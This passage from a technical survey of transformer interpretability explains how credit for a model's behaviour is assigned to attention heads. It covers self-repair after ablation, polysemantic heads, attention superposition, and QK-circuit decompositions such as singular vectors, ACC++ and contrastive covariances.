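To test this, Kamath and colleagues took the prompt with "yellow" and changed the query inputs of both sets of heads by strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No", even with moderate steering. This supports the claim that the colour features control the answer through these heads' attention. The experiment could distinguish the two sets only because they have separate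 QK circuits.

They also scaled the output of individual heads and found that scaling one concordance or discordance head was enough to flip the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" with concordance heads took more steering than changing "Yes" to "No" with discordance heads. So one head can determine the answer if its output is large enough, but this experiment doesn't show how much the head contributes at its normal strength or why it attends to "banana".

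### How later heads compensate

If heads compensate for one another, as Kamath and colleagues suspected, any single head would look less important than it is. Wang and colleagues had already seen something similar in GPT2-small. When they removed the name movers, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", started to copy the correct name.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a language model with 7 billion parameters. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs, which normally lowered the score of the most likely token, lowered it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Dropout, which randomly disables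 parts of a network during training, can't be the cause because the model was trained without it.

This evidence concerns whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed individual heads from several models on ordinary training text. They compared the change in the correct token's score with the change in the head's direct effect, which is the part of the score that comes straight from its output:

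$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

A token's logit is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Self-repair can reverse the ranking of two heads. Suppose head P directly adds 2 to the answer's logit, and later components restore 70 percent of that when P is removed. Head Q adds 1, and nothing compensates for its removal. Removing P lowers the logit by 0.6 and removing Q lowers it by 1, so Q appears more important even though P's direct contribution is twice as large.

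Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30 percent of self-repair to the final normalisation step rather than to other heads. Removing a head often makes the residual stream vector shorter, and the normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Freezing attention patterns wouldn't prevent this rescaling.

### Backup or standing opposition

A single removal can't show how the compensation works. Suppose again that a head adds 2 to the answer and removing it lowers the total by only 0.6. A backup head may have contributed 1.4 after the removal, or a later component may always subtract 70 percent of what the head writes, in which case removing the head also removes that −1.4.

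The difference affects how much credit the original head should get. With a backup head, removing the original head understates how much it contributed to the answer in the normal run. With constant opposition, the removal correctly measured the head's net effect of 0.6, but its direct contribution was still 2. A head loading and a removal experiment can therefore give different values and both be correct.

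Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish the two explanations by changing a signal gradually. They took pairs of true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each of four models that carried much of the verdict. They moved these neurons in steps from their normal activation, $\lambda = 1$, to their activation on the opposite statement, $\lambda = -1$. They then measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. If the component only switched on after losing the signal, its contribution should stay flat and then rise. Instead, most followed a straight line:

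$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the component responds to the signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. In GPT2-small, seven of the ten name-task heads that the intervention could reach also followed this linear relationship, and all seven opposed the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is existing opposition that disappears when the signal does.

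That would explain much of the apparent repair in these tasks, but their main experiments cover only true-or-false verdicts at a single answer position. They also found that normalisation accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. An important difference between the experiments is that removing a head shortens the residual stream, while swapping an activation for its opposite may not.

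In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence that opposition exists in ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where Wang and colleagues had found backup heads, so correction between neighbouring layers can't explain every case.

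It is also unclear how much compensation affects induction, the behaviour in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that induction heads did not seem to be subject to self-repair. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), removing the five strongest induction heads eliminated 3.6 to 63.7 percent of the gain from repeated text, depending on the model. Other heads can clearly perform induction too, but some may already have been doing so before the removal, with no need to change their attention to compensate.

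Freezing the attention patterns of later heads, as Kamath and colleagues did, prevents those heads from attending differently but doesn't stop MLPs from responding. McGrath and colleagues removed layer 23 of 32 and found that MLPs produced almost all of the compensation. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they can't compensate for one another. A Lorsa layer is an exception because another head can take the place of one that a researcher removes before applying the top-K rule.

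Removing heads in sets can reveal effects that single removals miss. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* first patches each of its model's 1,152 heads alone, then patches the highest-ranking ones together in sets of up to 128 or 256. This measures the selected heads' joint effect. But a head with a good backup may have little effect when patched alone, and so be left out of the sets.

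## Whether the attention head is the right unit for credit

Head loadings, path patching and removal experiments all assign credit to attention heads, individually or in sets. A head is a convenient unit because it has its own weights, but a model's computations don't necessarily divide up by head.

A polysemantic head carries out several unrelated behaviours, so a single name or score for it mixes them. In attention superposition, the model spreads one behaviour over several heads, and each shows only part of it. A head can also be hard to describe even though it does only one thing, because the behaviour needs many dimensions. For example, an induction head that can copy any word needs many directions to read and write those words.

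Researchers disagree about what "superposition" covers. He and colleagues expect superposition to produce both polysemantic heads and behaviours spread over several heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use the term only when a layer spreads computations over a smaller number of heads, so two heads that jointly carry out a single behaviour would not qualify.

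### Polysemantic heads without superposition

An MLP neuron writes in one fixed direction, and its activation determines only how much it writes. In an example from He and colleagues, one neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text. If its activation is 2 in both cases, later layers receive the same vector and need other neurons to distinguish them. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that this is superposition by definition.

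A head can write in as many directions as it has dimensions. Suppose a head has the OV circuit

$$W_{OV} = u_1 r_1^\top + u_2 r_2^\top$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are $u_1$ and $u_2$. If the head attends to a year, which the residual stream represents by $r_1$, it writes $u_1$. If it attends to a newline, represented by $r_2$, it writes $u_2$. A later feature that reads along $u_1$ responds to the year and ignores the newline, without any help from other heads. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition, although it can also be polysemantic because of superposition.

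One argument that He and colleagues give for attention superposition is that successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also handle acronyms and copying. This shows that models combine several behaviours in one head, but not that any of these behaviours extends to other heads, which weakens the argument.

Polysemanticity of this kind has little effect on a head loading, which measures only what the head carries from one source feature to one target feature. In the example, the loading of an edge from the year to a feature that reads $u_1$ excludes what the head writes along $u_2$. Scores for the whole head are a problem because removing the head removes both behaviours. Naming the head after one task also hides the other.

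The behaviours also compete for attention. Suppose a year scores 3 and ten other positions score 0, which gives the year a weight of 0.67. If an additional position also scores 3, only because of the head's other behaviour, the year's weight falls to 0.40, and the head moves less information about the year for a reason unrelated to years.

A QK-sharing group can be polysemantic in the same way if its members aren't clearly related in meaning. Credit for carrying information should then go to the individual member, because the group has no single function. But some terms in the group's QK attribution may serve only the other members.

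### What a broader sample of text shows

Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying attention heads, because a head often behaves differently on ordinary text than on the narrow task where researchers first noticed it. They used HeadVis to examine several heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Researchers already knew that one early head helps track the width of a line of text by attending from a newline to a previous one. HeadVis revealed two more behaviours. When the tokenizer splits a long word, the head attends from the later part to the earlier one, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also attends between the two tokens of a year, for example from "776" to "1" in 1776. These three behaviours account for most of the examples Luger and colleagues examined.

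To check whether the head itself treats these cases differently, Luger and colleagues collected its queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They then projected each set onto the directions in which it varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets, so they are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. They have not run the more direct test, which would be to build three heads that each carry out one behaviour and together reproduce the original. They also don't know whether superposition is involved as well.

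Even the simple behaviour for years had a limit that the attributions did not show. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. On individual examples, the QK attributions paired a key-side feature for the token "1" with a query-side feature for the three digits that follow, which fits a head that treats all years from 1000 to 1999 alike.

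A second head, known for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, gave different results. None of the texts on which it was most active contained a multiple-choice question, and its queries, keys and outputs formed a continuous cloud without clusters. Luger and colleagues compared its QK attributions on a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. The features differed each time but had similar roles. The key-side features marked some content as relevant, the query-side features indicated that the model was about to produce that content, and the OV circuit copied it.

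The head's key weights map some other features to nearly the same direction as the "correct answer" feature. The closest ones also mark relevant content, although they are almost perpendicular to "correct answer" in the residual stream. The head therefore seems to treat them as instances of the same thing. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature by the same measure are all about years.

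Luger and colleagues guess that the answer-selection head has one behaviour, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples, and they don't have a description of the head precise enough to test on a large sample.

It is unclear how many behaviours some heads have. Luger and colleagues tested another head on 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four, because the head's weights make a country's query point away from the keys of its own cities. But the pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues think they found only part of what the head does with places, and that this part may not be cleanly separable from the rest.

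### One behaviour split into many units

If the answer-selection head really has a single behaviour, that behaviour probably needs many dimensions, because the head matches many kinds of relevant content and copies whatever it finds. HeadVis also includes a simpler example, an induction head that works on rhymes. This head attends from "gleam" to the newline after an earlier "dream". Its QK circuit matches the vowel sounds, and its OV circuit copies the newline as an ordinary induction head would.

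In Lorsa, multi-token transcoders and SAEs trained on attention outputs, each unit writes in a single direction. Luger and colleagues point out that these methods split behaviours such as copying into many units, even where it might be better to understand the behaviour as a whole. A sum of $n$ one-dimensional OV circuits has rank at most $n$, so exactly reproducing a behaviour whose OV circuit has rank 40 takes at least 40 units.

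The Pythia-160M examples in He et al. look like the result of such splitting. Besides the induction head for "you", they list separate Lorsa heads for induction on "ve", on surnames, on abbreviations and in Italian text. These may be distinct behaviours in the original model, or parts of a more general behaviour, copying whatever followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

Splitting can mislead a researcher who compares prompts. After finding one Lorsa head for "you" and another for "ve", they could report two mechanisms where the model has one. Splitting need not cause a mistake on a single prompt. If the model copies "you", the Lorsa head for "you" may be the only relevant one active, and it receives the right amount of credit for this edge.

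If one behaviour is split among the heads in a QK-sharing group, the group is a better unit for credit than the individual head. The shared QK circuit describes the behaviour correctly, because the original model also uses one rule to decide where to attend, whatever it copies. An explanation of the behaviour therefore does not need to distinguish between the heads.

But it isn't clear how large such groups should be. Jermyn and colleagues expected a division between attention behaviours that need only one OV dimension and others, such as copying, that need many. They found no sign of this division in their transcoders, where cluster sizes varied smoothly, or in features learned jointly from two layers. Luger and colleagues also don't know how many dimensions a typical behaviour needs for its QK circuit. They suggest most might need between two and six, while some might need nearly all of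 a head's dimensions.

### The evidence for attention superposition

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Jermyn, Olah and Conerly show that superposition can arise in a toy model that has to reproduce five attention behaviours with only two heads. Each behaviour has a fixed, randomly generated OV circuit and a new random attention pattern on every sample. The model receives the five patterns and learns a matrix $M$ that combines them into two. It uses the same matrix to combine the OV circuits.

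The algebra shows what the two heads have to put up with. Let behaviour $k$ have the pattern $A^k$ and the OV circuit $W^k$, and let $m_k$ be the column of $M$ that states how strongly each head takes part in it. Before a final nonlinearity, the joint output of the heads at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{k,l} (m_k \cdot m_l) \sum_j A_{ij}^k W^l x_j .$$

The terms with $k = l$ are the behaviours the model should reproduce. In the other terms, the model copies the information for behaviour $l$ from the positions where behaviour $k$ attends. These interference terms would be zero if all the columns were perpendicular, but at most two directions in a plane can be perpendicular to each other. Five columns of length one, evenly spaced around a circle, would each have a dot product of 0.31 with their two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

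Interference matters less if the behaviours are sparse, because most of the unwanted terms are then zero. The researchers' results fit this. The columns of sparse OV circuits formed an arrangement much like those in earlier toy models that store more features than they have dimensions, while superposition tended not to appear with dense OV circuits.

However, this toy model has no QK circuits. It receives finished attention patterns and can subtract one from another, while a real head computes its pattern through a softmax, so it can't give any position a negative weight. The experiment explains why a model might benefit from superposition, but not how query and key weights could produce it.

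Multi-token transcoders look for something similar in a real language model. Each feature has an encoder that reads the residual stream at every earlier position $j$ and gives an activation $a_j$. The transcoder moves these activations to position $i$ with a mixture of the attention patterns of the original heads:

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h c_h A_{ij}^h \Big) a_j .$$

A decoder then writes $z_i$ in a single direction. The feature's weights $c_h$ are the same on every prompt. Jermyn and colleagues also call these weights head loadings, but they differ from the head loading of an edge, which depends on the prompt.

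Restricting each feature to a single head usually required two to four times as many active features, and the restricted features attended much more often between tokens that seemed unrelated. If each behaviour belonged to one head, a feature would need only one nonzero $c_h$, so the restriction should have made little difference. Jermyn and colleagues regard these results as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

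The difference may have other causes. If two induction heads copy the same information in parallel, the restricted version needs two active features where the full version needs one, even though each head is easy to understand alone. The full version can also subtract patterns. Many of its features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do.

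Induction features relied mostly on known induction heads and often formed clusters with nearly identical weights $c_h$. Such a cluster may be one high-dimensional copying behaviour that the transcoder had to split because each feature can write in only one dimension. Nearly identical weights are therefore not independent evidence of many behaviours in superposition.

Jermyn and colleagues also looked for behaviours that span layers. They concatenated the value vectors of all the heads in a layer and trained an SAE on the result, which they call an attention-value SAE. They trained one for layer 4, one for layer 10 and one for both layers together, because these layers contained the clearest induction heads. The joint SAE reached the same error with about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined. The researchers consider this significant evidence that attention uses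 representations that span layers.

But value vectors don't depend on attention patterns. If a word's identity stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, heads in both layers can read it, and one joint feature can replace two separate ones. The result shows that heads in the two layers read related information, not that they attend to the same positions or jointly carry out a behaviour.

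He and colleagues give two estimates of how many Lorsa heads draw on several original heads, about 25 percent and about half, which are also open to interpretation. The higher figure uses a 90 percent threshold, so a Lorsa head that gets 89 percent of its output from one original head counts as spread over two. Even an equal division doesn't have to mean superposition, since the Lorsa head for "you" draws on two original heads that each perform induction.

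Bushnaq and colleagues tested a behaviour spread across heads more directly. They split the weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into simple parts that can extend over several heads. In one layer, one head gave about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token, but other heads also attended to it. One part of the query weights and one part of the key weights, both active on almost every token, raised the scores of recent tokens in several heads. Removing this query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query part made no visible difference to average attention.

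The heads have different query and key weights overall, but one component they share explains their attention to recent tokens, which comes close to a shared QK circuit in an ordinary model. Their OV circuits read from mostly distinct parts of the residual stream, which weakly suggests that the heads carry different information from the same place. In most of the heads, the same query part also works with another key part to draw attention to punctuation, so the main previous-token head has at least one other behaviour. The shared component deserves credit for the attention to recent tokens, and the individual heads for the information they move.

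Even so, Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they suspect some behaviours are spread over several heads, but "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". This caution comes partly from Jermyn, a co-author who had earlier reported significant evidence for attention superposition.

The two positions are compatible because they use different standards of proof. Luger and colleagues want to see a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are considered together. They exclude a known set of heads that jointly control line breaks, because each of those heads is interpretable alone. The previous-token head of Bushnaq and colleagues and the two induction heads behind the "you" head would presumably fail the test for the same reason. The comparisons of active features average over many features and don't identify a particular behaviour. Spreading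 over heads therefore seems common, but it has not been shown to often make individual heads misleading.

### When a task fixes only the sum

An attention head in a language model that seems uninterpretable may be polysemantic or part of a larger circuit, or the researcher may have divided the computation wrongly. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study on the ICML 2026 programme, avoids this uncertainty by using artificial sequences.

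The model has to keep a separate estimate of each hidden factor behind a sequence, and it stores these estimates in perpendicular subspaces of the residual stream. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts this arrangement for any transformer that represents the factors separately, and proposes testing it by measuring how much the subspaces overlap. The task fixes only the heads' combined contribution to each factor, so a single head may contribute to more than one factor.

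Two heads can together estimate two factors without either head belonging to just one factor. Suppose the best estimate of factor P gives a token $d$ positions back a weight of $0.7^d$, while the best estimate of factor N gives it a weight of $(-0.7)^d$, which alternates in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, so no single head can produce the weights for N. But one head can attend to tokens at even distances and the other to tokens at odd distances. The OV circuit of the even head multiplies what it reads by 1.96 for both factors. The odd head multiplies it by 1.37 for P and by −1.37 for N.

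| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention of the even head | 0.51 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Attention of the odd head | 0 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Combined weight for P | 1 | 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Combined weight for N | 1 | −0.7 | 0.49 | −0.34 |

Neither head's attention pattern resembles the rule for P or N, although together the heads follow both rules exactly. Removing the odd head would damage both estimates. A researcher who studied only P could easily call that head a "P head" and miss its effect on N.

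The ICML study proposes effective subspace attention, a measure that combines attention patterns with OV circuits to recover the total contribution to each factor. A measure of this kind would give the last two rows of the example's table. The sum is the right unit for credit here because it corresponds to something the model has to compute.

This freedom is different from the ambiguity within a QK-sharing group. The even and odd heads have different patterns, so their individual contributions are real properties of this model that interventions can measure. But another model trained on the same task could divide the contributions differently between its heads. A statement about the sum of their contributions may therefore hold for both models when a statement about one head does not.

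Applying this to a language model is harder, because nobody knows in advance which factors it tracks or which heads to add together. Adding too many heads together can hide the mechanism. In the banana prompts, the concordance and discordance heads respond to the same colour features in opposite ways, so combining both sets into one total would hide how the model arrives at "Yes" or "No".

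## Splitting query-key scores into smaller parts

A head with several behaviours should have a part of its QK circuit for each. A QK attribution divides a head's scores among pairs of features, but it requires SAEs and can produce ten thousand terms for a single score. Several researchers have instead looked for a small number of parts in the QK circuit itself. Their methods leave the model unchanged, so the results describe the original heads rather than replacements.

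### Singular directions of a QK circuit

The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which connects one direction to one other direction. For a head with queries and keys of dimension $d$, it gives

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k\, \ell_k r_k^\top, \qquad s_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{d} \sigma_k\, (\ell_k \cdot x_i)(r_k \cdot x_j).$$

The vectors $\ell_k$ are perpendicular directions on the query side, and the $r_k$ are perpendicular directions on the key side. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures how strongly the head matches $\ell_k$ with $r_k$. In GPT2-small, each score has 64 such terms, however many features are active.

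The terms are useful for interpretation only if the singular directions correspond to features. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when they do in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy model that stores 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its one attention head had to attend whenever one chosen feature was present at the query and another at the key. After training, the head's QK circuit had a single large singular value, and the two singular directions for that value lined up with the two chosen features. In a larger version, with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to match 20 pairs of features, and each pair lined up with its own pair of singular directions.

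Singular directions are always perpendicular, so they can line up with several features only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. In the toy model, training moved the chosen features until they were perpendicular to all the others, probably because any overlap made the input harder to reconstruct.

Features in a language model may overlap more. Franco and colleagues prove that if a head should respond to only one pair of features, its query-side singular direction is proportional to $(XX^\top)^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the chosen query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur at the query. Suppose there are only two features in a plane, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The singular direction for the first feature is then perpendicular to the second and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the first. The head uses this direction to detect the first feature while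 ignoring the second, but the model represents the first feature in a different direction.

Singular directions are also ambiguous if two singular values are equal. The earlier head that matches singular words with singular words and plural words with plural words has the QK circuit $uu^\top + vv^\top$, whose singular values are both 1. If the query is $2u$ and the key is $u$, the directions $u$ and $v$ give the score of 2 as a single term. But $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ are equally valid singular directions, and they split the same score into two terms of 1.

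### From sparse scores to relative attention

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, used the SVD to trace how GPT2-small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. They ran 256 prompts and examined every case in which a head gave more than half its attention to one token other than the first. They hypothesised that only a few of the 64 terms would matter in each case.

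The method treats the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise and keeps the rest. For example, if a score of 4.2 consists of the terms 3.0, 1.5, 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and −0.7, the last four add up to −0.3 and count as noise, so the first two remain. In GPT2-small, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three.

The residual stream is a sum of the outputs of earlier components, which makes it possible to trace the remaining terms back to their origin. If an earlier head adds the vector $o$ at the query position, Franco and Crovella estimate its contribution as

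$$\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{\sigma_k}\; \ell_k \cdot o,$$

where $S$ is the set of remaining terms. At the key position they use $r_k$ in place of $\ell_k$. The square root divides each singular value equally between the two sides, which is a convention. The whole calculation needs only one run of the model, with no removals that could lead other heads to compensate.

But the noise rule looks at one score in isolation. A term that adds the same amount at every position can pass the rule, although it cancels in the softmax. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore replaced the score with a quantity that takes the other positions into account. *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, their poster on the same work, defines it as the relative attention

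$$s_{im} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \ne m} s_{ij},$$

the score at the position of interest, $m$, minus the average score at the other $n-1$ positions. A term that is the same everywhere contributes nothing to it. Because relative attention is linear in the scores, it also divides exactly among singular directions and then among earlier components.

For each case, they look for the smallest set of singular directions that accounts for the relative attention, then for the smallest set of components that wrote along those directions. They call what these components wrote a signal. The sets of directions were consistently small, and changing the signals changed the model's performance. Some signals controlled how heads directed spare attention to the start of the text. Heads read these signals from the keys in GPT2-small and from the query in Google's Gemma-2 2B.

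Relative attention counts all the other positions equally, while in the softmax only positions with high scores matter much. Suppose three positions have scores of 2, 3 and −4, and one component produces the −4. The relative attention of the second position is 4, and half of it comes from this component, which lowers the average of the other two scores from 1 to −1. But without the component, the third score would be 0, and the second position's attention weight would fall only from 0.73 to 0.71. A method based on relative attention can therefore easily include a component in the circuit even though it hardly affects the attention weight.

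### ACC++

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, removed this weakness in a method they call ACC++, after the attention-causal communication (ACC) of the 2025 paper. It explains the attention weight itself:

1. Choose a head, a query position, and a key position that receives a lot of attention.
2. Write the residual stream at the query position as a sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and split each output along the head's singular directions. Each candidate signal is the output of one component along one direction.
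3. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight.
4. Remove the candidates from the head's input, largest first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the explanation.

The same steps apply to the key side, where each removal affects every key position at once. Franco and colleagues start from the components that directly affect the model's answer. They explain the attention of each head among them, then repeat this for the earlier heads it identifies.

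In the third step, they scale all the scores up from zero, where attention is uniform, to their actual values, and add up a candidate's effect along the way. This procedure is called Integrated Gradients. If a candidate adds $t_{ij}$ to the score at each position $j$, its contribution to the attention weight at position $m$ is

$$\int_0^1 A_{im}(\lambda) \Big( t_{im} - \sum_j A_{ij}(\lambda)\, t_{ij} \Big)\, d\lambda,$$

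where $A(\lambda)$ is the attention pattern when all scores are multiplied by $\lambda$. A candidate gets credit only if it raises the score at $m$ by more than it raises the other scores on average, and positions with more attention count for more in that average. The contributions of all candidates add up to the difference between the actual attention weight and uniform attention.

On the name task, Franco and colleagues set the threshold at 2.5 times uniform attention. The signals the procedure finds are enough to explain the attention, but they may not be all the signals that contribute to it. Suppose a head can attend to ten positions, three components raise the score at one of them by 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and all other scores are zero. That position has an attention weight of 0.80, and the threshold is 0.25. Removing the first component lowers the weight to 0.48, and removing the second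 lowers it to 0.21. This is below the threshold, so the procedure stops and leaves the third component out of the circuit, although it supplied a quarter of the score.

The resulting graphs are much smaller than those of the 2025 method. These are the averages for the name task:

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
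| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

A small graph is no advantage if it leaves out important signals. Franco and colleagues found that theirs overlapped with circuits from earlier research about as much as before. Removing its signals also damaged performance on the name task far more than removing random ones, although it hardly changed the residual stream vectors (the cosine similarity between the vectors before and after removal was close to 0.99). Most signals used only one singular direction.

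They then asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts in which it was strongest, and to judge whether the description also fitted other texts. By their criterion, 63 percent of the signals in GPT2-small were interpretable, 50 percent in Pythia-160M and 31 percent in Gemma-2 2B. The criterion is lenient, since a description only has to fit the strongest texts significantly more often than random ones. The low figure for Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models, is a reason to doubt that singular directions match features equally well in every model.

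The descriptions can still show why a head attends to a word. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT2-small copies the correct name in both versions of the name task. When the correct name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and head 9 attends to that mark. When the correct name comes first, head 9 relies on more general signals about repeated structures. Kissane and colleagues had already found a similar difference between the two versions. Franco and colleagues also traced the task in four languages and found that the multilingual model mGPT used largely the same components in all four, but often with different signals for each language.

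In models with rotary position encoding, the QK matrix depends on the distance between the tokens. ACC++ applies the rotations to the token vectors instead of the matrix, so each head needs only one matrix and one SVD. The scores remain exact, but shifting both tokens by one position can change the contributions of individual directions, even though the total score stays the same.

ACC++ uses only the QK circuit and the residual stream to explain attention, so it gives all members of a QK-sharing group the same explanation. A trace may still include one member and omit another, because it starts from the components that affect the answer. ACC++ can also distinguish members that supply signals to a later head, because each writes its own output, but this difference is arbitrary for original heads with identical patterns.

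### Contrastive covariances

Singular directions come from a head's weights alone, and the researcher has to work out afterwards what each one means. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) choose a feature first, then compare cases in which the query and key match on it with cases in which they don't.

For each case, they multiply the query vector $q$ by the transposed key vector $k$, which gives a $d \times d$ matrix of all products between their coordinates. They average these matrices over the matching cases and over the non-matching cases, and take the difference:

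$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[ q k^\top \mid \text{match} \right] - \mathbb{E}\left[ q k^\top \mid \text{no match} \right].$$

If everything else about the keys is the same in both sets of cases, the other contributions cancel, and $\Delta C$ contains only the interaction due to the chosen feature. An SVD of $\Delta C$ then gives the query and key directions that the head uses for this feature. Lee and colleagues estimate the number of dimensions by counting how many singular values are needed to reach 99 percent of the sum of all the squared singular values.

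Lee and colleagues first tested this on a retrieval task with a known solution. An attention head receives 16 vectors, each of which contains two hidden variables and one of ten labels. Another vector, the selector, contains the same two variables as one of the 16, but in a different encoding. The head has to find the matching vector and output its label, or payload. They trained heads of dimension 8 and 16 on variables with 2 to 12 dimensions.

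The method recovered each variable's number of dimensions as long as the two variables together had fewer dimensions than the head. When Lee and colleagues swapped the coordinates for both variables between the correct key and another key, all the attention moved to the other key. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect.

When the variables had more dimensions than the head, the head stored both variables in overlapping directions and the method recovered the wrong numbers. Even when the head had enough dimensions, it treated the independent coordinates of each variable separately. A head may therefore split a feature that a researcher defines as one unit into several.

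Lee and colleagues then applied the method to the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They began with filter heads, which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. Using 2,000 prompts, they compared keys in the requested category with keys outside it. For each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, $\Delta C$ had only one dimension. Swapping the coordinates in these five dimensions moved attention from an item in one category to an item in another much more effectively than swapping those in five random dimensions. But some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use other information.

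A second experiment studied how models keep track of which things belong together. The prompts listed nine objects, each in its own box, and asked which box contained one of them. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by its identity. Lee and colleagues isolated position by always asking about the same object and shuffling the list. They isolated identity by keeping the list in order and replacing the object they asked about with a different one. They examined nine heads in Llama that attended to the correct box in at least 30 percent of cases.

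Position usually took up two or three of each head's 128 dimensions, and identity took up nine or ten. Swapping either set of coordinates moved part of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it. The heads therefore combine position and identity when attending to the same token, which the attention pattern alone would not show.

Lee and colleagues divided the scores between these two reasons by splitting the query vector into a part in the position subspace, a part in the identity subspace and a remainder. The score is linear in the query, so it splits into three parts that add up exactly to the original score. If the two subspaces overlap, the overlap counts towards whichever the researcher removes first. They removed the position subspace first because it has fewer dimensions.

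In the one example sentence shown, identity contributes more than position, and part of each score remains unexplained. No average size is reported for this remainder, and an average would be hard to interpret because part of the remainder may cancel in the softmax. The intervention results are better evidence, and they suggest that position and identity account for most, but not all, of the attention to the correct box.

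The method uses only queries and keys, so $\Delta C$ is the same for all heads in a QK-sharing group. It can differ between heads in Llama's grouped-query attention because those heads have separate queries.

Contrastive covariances could, however, expose the mistake in the earlier example with features M and T, in which two original heads responded to one feature each but their Lorsa counterparts responded to both. If a researcher varied M and kept T constant, $\Delta C$ would be zero in the original T head but nonzero in its Lorsa counterpart. But the researcher would already have to suspect that M and T were involved, and would probably have to write prompts that separate them.

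### QK diagonalization

Jermyn and colleagues tried to find the parts of a QK circuit without choosing features in advance. In a QK attribution, every query-side feature can interact with every key-side feature. In QK diagonalization, the researchers learn new features for the head's queries and keys, and allow the first query feature to interact only with the first key feature, the second only with the second, and so on. If $a_f(q_i)$ and $b_f(k_j)$ are the activations of the two halves of pair $f$, the reconstructed score is

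$$\hat{s}_{ij} = \sum_f a_f(q_i)\, b_f(k_j).$$

A hundred active pairs would then contribute a hundred terms instead of ten thousand. Jermyn and colleagues applied the softmax to these scores and trained the features to reproduce the head's attention pattern, with penalties to keep most features inactive. In a variant that handles several heads together, a learned weight determines how much each pair contributes to each head's scores.

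With one-dimensional features, Jermyn and colleagues had trouble reaching their target, a normalised error below about 0.25 with far fewer active pairs than the head has dimensions. The target is sensible because the SVD already reproduces every score exactly with one term per dimension.

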